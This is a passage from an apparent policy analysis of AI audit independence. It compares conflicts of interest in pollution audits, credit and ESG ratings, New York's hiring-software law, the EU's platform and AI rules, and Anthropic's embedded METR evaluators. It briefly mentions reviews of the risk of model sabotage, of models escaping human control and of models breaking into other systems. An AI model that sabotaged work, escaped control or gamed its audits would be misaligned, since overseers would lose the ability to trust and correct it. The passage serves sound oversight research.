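Fixing the price did not remove the pressure, because drivers could still choose their garage. This suggests that a flat fee would have achieved little in Gujarat if factories had still picked their auditors. Occasional inspection wasn't enough either. In 2010, New York checked its test sites nearly 7,000 times, openly or undercover, and suspended or revoked 175 licences.

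The garages wanted repair business rather than the test fee, which was $11 or $27 depending on the area. A loyal customer could bring in thousands of dollars of repairs, and failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year. For many AI audit providers, the equivalent of repair business is the larger contract to fix what the audit finds or to advise the client on its next system.

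### ESG raters with a new owner

A company can influence a rating it doesn't pay for. When Moody's took over the ESG rater Vigeo-Eiris and S&P took over RobecoSAM, the new owners were already collecting credit rating fees from many of the companies those raters rated.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) studied two ESG raters before and after new owners took them over. It used more than 25,000 ratings to compare the new owners' existing clients with other companies. After the takeovers, the two raters gave higher scores to companies that were already paying the new owners. These companies are unlikely to have simply improved, because the study benchmarked the scores against the average rating from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, which did not change hands in these deals.

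Li and colleagues found that the generous scores helped the clients issue more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and helped the parent agencies keep their credit rating business. These scores also predicted later ESG news less well, as one would expect if the extra points had come from the commercial relationship.

The large accounting firms that sell AI audits also sell tax advice, financial audits and consulting, often to the same companies. A rule that covers only the AI audit fee would leave out most of what those companies pay the firms.

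### Four pressures and their remedies

These studies involve pressures that tend to occur together but need different remedies.

| Pressure on the auditor | Remedy | Main cost | Use in AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the auditor | An outside body assigns one | The auditor may lack the right expertise and must learn the system from scratch | No known scheme |
| The client pays the auditor | A flat fee from a common pool | Somebody has to collect the money and set the right fee | Government testers only, paid by taxpayers |
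| The auditor hopes to sell other services | A ban on selling them around the time of the audit | The client loses advice from people who know its system | Some certification and platform audits |
| The client controls the scope | A law or the report's users set a minimum scope | The minimum goes out of date, and developers tune their systems to it | New York City's hiring law, narrowly |

The usual compromise is rotation, in which the client has to change auditors every few years but picks the next one itself. Gujarat already limited an auditor to three consecutive years at a factory, and its audits were still largely fictional. When Congress reformed American financial auditing in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Random assignment goes much further by removing the client's choice, and it can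 still take expertise into account. An AI oversight body could draw at random from the firms qualified to test hiring software and keep the same firm in place for three years, so that a new firm would not have to learn the system for each audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind. None of the main current arrangements for AI audits assigns auditors at random. Under AIUC-1, Connecticut's pilot and the White House's deadline for external auditors, developers can choose their own.

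Pooling the fees is difficult because someone has to set the price. The Gujarat fee was nearly twice the going rate, and a lower one might have brought back invented readings. AI systems differ far more than textile factories, so a flat fee would overpay auditors of simple products and tempt auditors of complex ones to do less thorough work. Setting fees by type of system would help. A weaker measure is to charge up front, as New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to do in 2008, which reduces the reward for promising a good grade. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and covers the algorithms that recommend content. It forbids audit fees that depend on the result, although the platform still pays the auditor.

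Bans on consulting have the best support in law. The American reforms of 2002 stop financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for the next 12. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers face a similar ban. Direct evidence from India also supports such rules. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker (2018) found that credit rating agencies there gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them, and that these companies defaulted more often than their ratings implied. A ban would mainly hurt small AI audit firms, many of which sell both tests and fixes and might not survive on tests alone.

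Back-checks can't correct for a client's control over what an audit covers. In Gujarat, regulations listed the pollutants to measure, so a factory that wanted a good report needed an auditor who would write down false numbers. An AI developer can get a good report from an honest auditor by asking an easy question, as Pymetrics arguably did. An inspector who repeated that audit would get the same answer and rate the auditor as accurate. New York City's law on hiring software limits this choice by requiring the auditor to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. But the law doesn't require the auditor to compare rates by age or disability, or to check whether the software picks good employees.

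The same law's conflict-of-interest rule bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, or who hold a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. Most existing rules for AI audits likewise cover consulting and ownership but not the choice and payment of the auditor, which are two of the things that the researchers changed in Gujarat.

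### Auditors paid by investors or by the state

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that every payer has an interest in the result. An investor who owns a bond would like it to have a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply would prefer a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports that investor-paid ratings seem to be biased towards the positions of the rater's clients. The bias is smaller when the rated company has more sophisticated investors, presumably because they notice it. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

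Owners can have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that companies tend to get higher ESG ratings from an agency when the two have a large shareholder in common. If a change in the agency's ownership creates such a link, that agency raises the company's rating, while other agencies' ratings of the company stay the same. Companies rated highly by an agency linked to them in this way often do worse on ESG later. So even a rater that takes no money from the companies it rates may favour some of them.

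The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and argues that ratings that borrowers pay for are less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even during the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This is weak support, because an agency could raise every rating by two steps without changing the order. The argument would still hold, but investors who relied on the top grade would lose money. Similarly, a regulator in Gujarat might have ranked the factories fairly well from reports that nearly all showed compliance.

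It is also unclear what investor-paid auditing would look like for AI. The closest equivalent is an audit paid for by a system's customers. A bank would want to know whether the system leaked its data, and would probably get an honest answer. An employer that had already taken a year to install CV-ranking software might prefer not to hear that it was unfair, much as a bondholder would rather not see a downgrade.

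Evidence on auditors paid by the state is thinner and points both ways. Gujarat introduced private audits because its High Court believed that the state's own inspections were failing. But Benjamin Olken (2007) found that government auditors could make a large difference in Indonesia. In an experiment with road projects in more than 600 villages, telling villages that a government audit was certain, rather than 4% likely, cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Officials also began giving more project jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to catch.

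Neither case shows whether state auditors lean towards the interests of the state. Governments have clear interests in AI, since they buy AI systems for police forces and welfare offices, and many want their national AI companies to succeed. A public tester that relies on developers' goodwill for access, as the UK AI Security Institute does, also risks losing that access if it publishes a harsh report.

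The biases of investors and states are therefore real, though nobody has shown that they are as large as the one in Gujarat, where auditors falsely passed most of the factories that broke the particulate limit. Changing who pays may also do less than having someone else repeat a sample of the measurements, which would work with any payer. The people repeating the measurements would need oversight too, because Duflo and colleagues warn that they might start to collude with the auditors over a period longer than the two-year study.

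## Can outsiders see how an audit reached its result?

Outsiders can repeat an auditor's measurements only if they know what the auditor measured and how. The three government institutes that got different maths scores from one model found the cause by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. A customer who sees only a certificate can't check the code or the answers. The auditor could publish some of this missing information without harm, but other parts would ruin the test if they became public.

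### What an audit can hide

| Hidden information | Who most needs it | What they could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Customers and the people the system affects | The auditor answered an easier question than the one they care about |
| Test items | An inspector or a second auditor | The items are too few, don't resemble real use, or were known to the developer |
| Scoring method and pass mark | Customers and regulators | The system barely passed, or the auditor chose the pass mark after seeing the results |
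| Raw outputs | An inspector or a second auditor | A program or an AI judge marked answers wrongly |
| The auditor's access | Everyone who relies on the audit | The auditor took the developer's word for something |
| Terms of the contract | Everyone who relies on the audit | The client narrowed the scope or could have blocked publication |

The criteria are the easiest part of an audit to disclose and probably matter most to the public. For example, saying that CV-ranking software "passed a gender bias test" means little unless the auditor explains whether the test compared all applicants or only the qualified ones.

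A true statement about a threshold can also mislead. In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. The testing group METR read the confidential version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. Someone who saw only the public report could not tell whether the figure was close to 2 or nearer 1.2.

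Readers are less likely to notice that evidence is missing when a company summarises it than when the company redacts it. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in its February 2026 risk report. But METR noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

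Contract terms are the easiest barrier to overlook. HireVue let people read its audit only if they accepted conditions on using it, but readers could at least see those conditions. A developer that commissions two audits and publishes one usually has no duty to mention the other, so outsiders may not know it exists.

### The case for secrecy

Audit vendors have three good reasons to keep some things private. The first is commercial. A firm that has spent a year writing 1,000 test questions could lose its main asset if a competitor copied them.

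The second is security, because attackers could follow a detailed account of how testers got an agent to leak customer records. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test less valid. It says they should still document their methods, the configuration they tested and the uncertainty in their results.

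The third reason is that developers may train their models on published tests, knowingly or not. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new school maths problems to match a popular published set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

Keeping some test questions secret solves much of the third problem. Suppose a vendor writes 200 questions, publishes a random 100 and keeps the rest secret. If a model gets 95 of the published questions right but only 80 of the secret ones, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and the published questions were probably in its training data. The vendor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret questions before the test. This is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if even one word is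 changed. An inspector who later receives the questions can then confirm that the auditor didn't replace the hard ones after seeing the results.

Another solution is to show the evidence only to a regulator or a peer reviewer. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with access to evidence the public could not see. METR found the report's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. This is useful, but readers have to trust METR instead of judging the evidence themselves.

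A secure access environment lets outsiders work with confidential material without taking it away. British statisticians use this method for sensitive records. Approved researchers analyse the data on a controlled system, and staff check the results before releasing them. A second auditor could test a developer's model in the same way and leave with only the scores. But if the developer runs the computers, it may be able to see the auditor's secret test questions, so a third party should probably host the test.

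The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". This gives developers wide discretion over when to use them. None of the three reasons for secrecy justifies hiding the audit's criteria, how much access the auditor had or who paid.

### Why more disclosure can mean more disagreement

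Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi (2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more, not less, about companies that disclosed more ESG information. They compared ratings of the same companies by MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, and used a Bloomberg score to measure how much each company disclosed.

Companies that disclose a lot may be harder to rate for other reasons, so the researchers also followed individual companies over time. Raters disagreed more about a company when it increased its disclosure. Disagreement also rose in countries that made ESG disclosure compulsory, compared with countries that did not. Both findings make it more likely that disclosure itself increased the disagreement.

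Christensen and colleagues think raters disagree more after disclosure because they have more information to interpret and no agreed rules for interpreting it. Suppose a company publishes nothing about injuries at work, and two raters both assume the industry average of two per million hours. Then the company reveals that its rate is three, down from five the year before. One rater rewards the improvement and the other penalises the high rate. The researchers also found more disagreement about outcomes, such as injuries, than about policies, and disclosure seemed to increase disagreement about outcomes more.

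If AI audits work the same way, reviews of a developer's policies may agree with each other more than tests of what its software does, without being more informative. The proposal that every client give its auditor a standard list of facts also seems slightly weaker, since the list could give auditors new facts to disagree about.

This study measured disclosure by the rated companies, not by the raters, though it is sometimes used as an argument against transparency in general. When an auditor publishes its method, other auditors learn nothing new about the system, but readers learn why two audits of it differ, even if the results stay as far apart as before. The EU's new rules for ESG ratings mostly require disclosure by the raters, and the study doesn't show whether that helps.

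### What users of ESG ratings can find out

The best evidence on what users of ESG ratings want to know comes from the FCA's surveys of the British market, reported in *Understanding the UK ESG Ratings Market* (Botsis, Ennis and colleagues, 2025). The FCA surveyed financial firms in late 2024 and rating providers in early 2025. Of the 195 firms that gave usable answers, 111 used ESG ratings. The response rate was only 12%, so firms with complaints may be over-represented.

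Users complained about missing information more often than about information that was too complicated:

| Users had difficulty with | Too little information | Too complex |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what a rating measures | 33% | 13% |
| Getting at its methods or data sources | 38% | 19% |

Of the 26 providers that answered, 85% said they supplied a general description of their methods, but only 58% supplied a detailed one, and 27% offered regular evaluations of how well their methods worked. Nineteen said that they or their parent company sold other products or services to the companies they rated, but only 42% disclosed possible conflicts of interest.

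Secrecy also creates work for users. An estimated 63% of firms that obtained outside ratings used their own staff to check them, assigning an average of almost three full-time employees. Across the industry, that would be about 10,000 people, although the margin of error runs from under 1,000 to more than 20,000. These staff spent about a fifth of their time resolving problems with providers or asking for information that was hard to get.

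Users put little pressure on providers to be open. Transparency made up only 8% of the factors that firms named when choosing a provider, compared with 17% for breadth of coverage. Buyers of AI audits will probably demand even less openness, because an employer that buys one CV-ranking product is unlikely to have three people free to check the product's audit.

### A disclosure standard for evaluators

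Some evaluators of advanced AI have begun to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators are supposed to disclose conflicts of interest, the access they had and any limits the developer placed on what they could publish.

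Trade secrecy should not keep these parts of an audit private, so the standard is right to start with them. But it is voluntary, and most of its adopters seem to be the research organisations behind it. Firms that sell audits of hiring software have more to lose than those organisations do by admitting that a client restricted their work.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic is now trying a more ambitious approach, in which outsiders work inside the company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every developer of the most advanced AI give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors.

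Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also names Accenture as an evaluator. The consulting firm sells services built on Anthropic's models, so readers would need to know the terms of that arrangement to judge how independent the firm is.

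METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

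Critics worry most about capture, in which embedded evaluators come to see things as the company does. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". However, Chiodo also thinks that a million documents can be as useless as none, so auditors need access to people more than to documents.

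Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent, but it is a mixed one. In a 2009 review commissioned by the New York Federal Reserve, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, found its supervision staff too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors also had legal powers that METR lacks. METR publicly criticised Anthropic in a review in May, but that was five months before its staff had desks there.

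Karpf (2026) asks more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders' access still depends on the company's consent. Three days before Amodei's proposal, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

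### The redacted METR report

Redaction can prevent outsiders from seeing much of the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

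For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas in October it had described only narrow categories that it could redact. The assessment may have had its own agreement, but a reader who knew only the October terms would have expected to see more. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

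Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Amodei has promised the company will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a figure can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing.

The House of Commons committee that covers business and technology has tried to see the evidence. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a committee that offers to keep them confidential, unless Anthropic expects a leak.

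METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing it might well have produced more disagreement, as disclosure did with ESG ratings. Here the disagreement would have been useful, because readers now see one group's judgement of ambiguous evidence and can't form their own.

In a related argument, Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra also thinks that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This argument applies fully to the systems that embedded evaluators are meant for,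 but less to the CV-ranking software, because auditors already know how to compare shortlisting rates.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the facts below to judge an audit. An auditor can provide all of them without publishing its secret test items or the developer's code.

- The question the auditor tried to answer, who chose it, and what the audit left out.
- The exact version and settings of the system, the date of the tests, and the changes that would make the result out of date.
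- The measure and the pass mark, and whether the auditor fixed them before seeing the results.
- The number and source of the test items, and whether the developer could have seen them.
- The actual result with its margin of error, including refusals and failed tests, as well as the verdict.
- Who or what marked the answers, and how often a second judge agreed.
- The access the auditor asked for, what the developer refused, and which facts the auditor took on trust.
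- Who chose and paid the auditor, what else it sells to the client, and whether it knows of other audits of the same system.
- Who could edit or block the report, what they removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it.

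## What happens when regulators rely on private audits?

Regulatory reliance, in which a law or regulator treats a private audit or rating as evidence of compliance, can quickly create thousands of customers for auditors. Many of them will have no use for an accurate finding. A detailed report would help a customer who wanted to know how good the software was, but a company that buys an audit because a law requires one may care only that the report exists.

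Suppose a lenient audit costs £10,000 and everyone in the trade knows it never finds anything. Few companies would buy it. Then a regulator announces that it will fine any company without an audit £100,000 and will accept a report from any auditor. The lenient audit is now worth up to £100,000 to a company with no other audit, even though it still never finds anything. A strict audit would satisfy the regulator no better, so the law gives the company no reason to pay more for one.

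Legal rewards work much like fines. If certification gives developers a defence in court, they will pay up to the value of that defence for a certificate, no matter who issues it. This distortion shrinks if the regulator rejects poor reports or if large customers also read the reports.

Relying on private audits also has advantages. A law can make companies pay for audits that many would never buy voluntarily, and it can oblige them to hand over data that the auditor could otherwise only request. A regulator with few engineers can get far more systems examined than it could examine itself. Whether these advantages outweigh the distortion depends mostly on what the regulator does with the reports.

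### Credit ratings as a licence

American bank regulators began using credit ratings in the 1930s, and in 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, provided the ratings came from "nationally recognized" agencies. The SEC didn't define the term and decided case by case which agencies qualified. Rules for money market funds, insurers and pension funds later used ratings in similar ways.

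In 1999 Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, argued that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences". A high rating let a borrower sell its bonds to banks and funds that could not buy lower-rated ones. The borrower would pay for that access even if the rating gave investors no new information. Partnoy thought this explained why the agencies stayed so profitable even though their ratings often changed only after market prices had moved.

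Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010) separated a rating's value as a regulatory licence from the value of its information. A Canadian agency, DBRS, was already rating American companies when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Recognition added no new information about those companies, but it let investors use DBRS ratings to satisfy the rules. Afterwards, yields fell on bonds that DBRS rated more highly than its rivals did, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. The effect was larger near the border of investment grade, which many of the rules used as a cutoff.

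The licence is a more likely explanation for the effect than an improvement in DBRS's reputation after recognition. If its reputation had improved, its low ratings should have started to hurt borrowers too, but the effect came mainly from ratings that were better than its rivals'.

A licence can also give a rating agency less reason to do research. In a mathematical model by Christian Opp and two colleagues (2013), investors pay more for bonds with informative ratings, so an agency spends money to find out which borrowers are sound. As the regulatory benefit of a high rating grows, borrowers want the rating regardless of what it reveals. Beyond a certain point, the agency earns the most by doing no research and giving out high ratings.

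Regulators' reliance on private credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis is a loose parallel. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Regulators' reliance on ratings was only one of the causes, alongside bad models and fees from the issuers, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

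### Taking the ratings out of the rules

In 2010 Congress tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to remove references to them from its rules and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. The bank regulators redefined "investment grade" to mean that a borrower has an adequate capacity to meet its commitments, and made banks responsible for judging whether a borrower does. The SEC didn't finish removing ratings from its main rule on money market funds until 2015.

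The change affected the market much less than its supporters had hoped. Private contracts and investment mandates still refer to ratings, and the three largest agencies still issue more than 90% of them. When the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme to buy corporate bonds in 2020, it used ratings to decide which companies qualified.

A replacement can also be laxer than the rating. The federal law did not bind state insurance regulators, but they had already stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses instead. Bo Becker and two colleagues (2022) found that the new system greatly reduced the capital insurers had to hold against these securities. Insurers then became more likely to keep downgraded securities.

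Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies liable, as experts, for ratings that issuers quoted in a prospectus. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. But SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed bonds to disclose ratings in the prospectus, so new public sales of these bonds stopped. The SEC suspended its disclosure requirement within days and later extended the suspension indefinitely. If a law made AI audits compulsory and auditors fully liable for mistakes, auditors could likewise refuse to take part and force the regulator to suspend the requirement.

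### New York's law on hiring software

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For the CV-ranking software, the ratio for women was 0.6 (30% divided by 50%). The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

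Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which looks perfect. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, men get interviews at nine times the rate of women. An auditor could follow the rules exactly and miss this disparity.

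The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. The auditor needs no licence, qualification or accreditation, but must be capable of objective and impartial judgement and must not have certain ties to the tool, its vendor or the employer.

The employer must publish a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must also tell candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them. Publication is meant to be the main safeguard, because applicants and campaigners are supposed to see bad ratios and object.

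### How few employers published anything

In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is outside its scope, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

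Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The software may really treat groups that equally, but selective publication would produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish but only four of the 40 do, 94% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

Interviews suggest that some employers disclose audits selectively. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law, and heard of employers that paid for an audit and then kept it private on their lawyers' advice. Auditors also struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective audit regime, and that auditors, vendors and employers had largely decided among themselves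 what the law meant in practice. Sixteen interviews were too few to show how often employers withheld a bad result.

An employer's lawyer could easily justify that advice. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 250 working days could owe as much as $374,000. If complying costs $20,000, an illustrative figure, ignoring the law is cheaper unless the chance of paying the full penalty is at least about 5%. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 also gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

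### What the State Comptroller found

The chance of a penalty seems to have been well below 5%. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. The department had received two complaints in the two years to June 2025.

Even applicants who discover that software has scored them may struggle to complain. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, which failed to direct 75% of the calls properly to the department.

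The department had also looked at 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They worked largely from the companies' websites, so the department could have found more without testing any software. The department broadly accepted the Comptroller's recommendations, which included looking for violations without waiting for complaints and making better use of the city's technology experts.

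New York required audits, but demand for them was weak because employers could skip them at little risk. By contrast, a bond without a credit rating lost buyers immediately. Stricter enforcement would increase demand for audits, but employers under pressure to publish one would also have more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has stronger enforcement. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges whether the company has met each of its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections.

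That duty is much harder to audit than an impact ratio. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) points out that the act requires platforms to examine things such as their content moderation and interface design, but does not specify a method for studying algorithms that keep changing. Auditors have to decide whether a platform was diligent, but they have no agreed test for this.

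The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish the audit and its response. New York's law, by contrast, lets an employer publish a bad ratio and do nothing about it.

Platforms published the first full set of reports in late 2024. The large accounting firms carried out most of the audits, though X used FTI Consulting and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist firm. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The public most needed a second opinion on those duties, though an auditor might reasonably not want to prejudge an investigation.

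Before those reports came out, Terzis and colleagues warned that traditional auditors could weaken important parts of the act. They feared that standard procedures, chains of subcontractors and tight deadlines would crowd out researchers' more ambitious methods. They based the warning on the law, companies' consultation responses and auditors' advertised services. The dominance of the accounting firms is consistent with their prediction but doesn't prove that the audits were poor.

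The act's best protection against poor audits is that the Commission does not have to accept their findings. It can investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. Independent researchers can also apply to the authorities for a platform's internal data, so audits are not the only source of inside information about how the platform works.

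### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

For most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as "high-risk", including hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer checks its own system against the act's requirements and signs a declaration. The maker of the CV-ranking software would have to test it and keep detailed documentation, but no outside body would have to confirm any of this before the software went on sale.

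| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever those rules require, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

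Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were late. National authorities will be able to inspect systems after they go on sale, demand documents and, in some cases, see the source code. These inspections are the main outside check on hiring software, and their quality will depend on how many engineers each country employs.

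Where the act does require an outside body, it uses "notified bodies", mostly private firms that a national authority has approved. The developer chooses one and pays it. The notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the developer's evidence does not satisfy it.

Europe has used notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s. Their worst failure shows how an auditor can grant a legally required certificate without testing the product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. TÜV Rheinland, its German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company repeatedly, but did not test the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010 after a surprise inspection. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

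In a case brought by one of them, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, which most developers will not do, but an approved file would look the same whether or not the developer had deceived the auditor.

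### The White House accord

The American government has asked for audits without passing a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

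- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

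The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break public promises to consumers.

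The companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord describes a different job, assessing whether a company's controls work, and an auditor could do either without the other.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls, a month after they hire someone to assess those controls. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it received no findings for two years.

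### Who qualifies as an auditor

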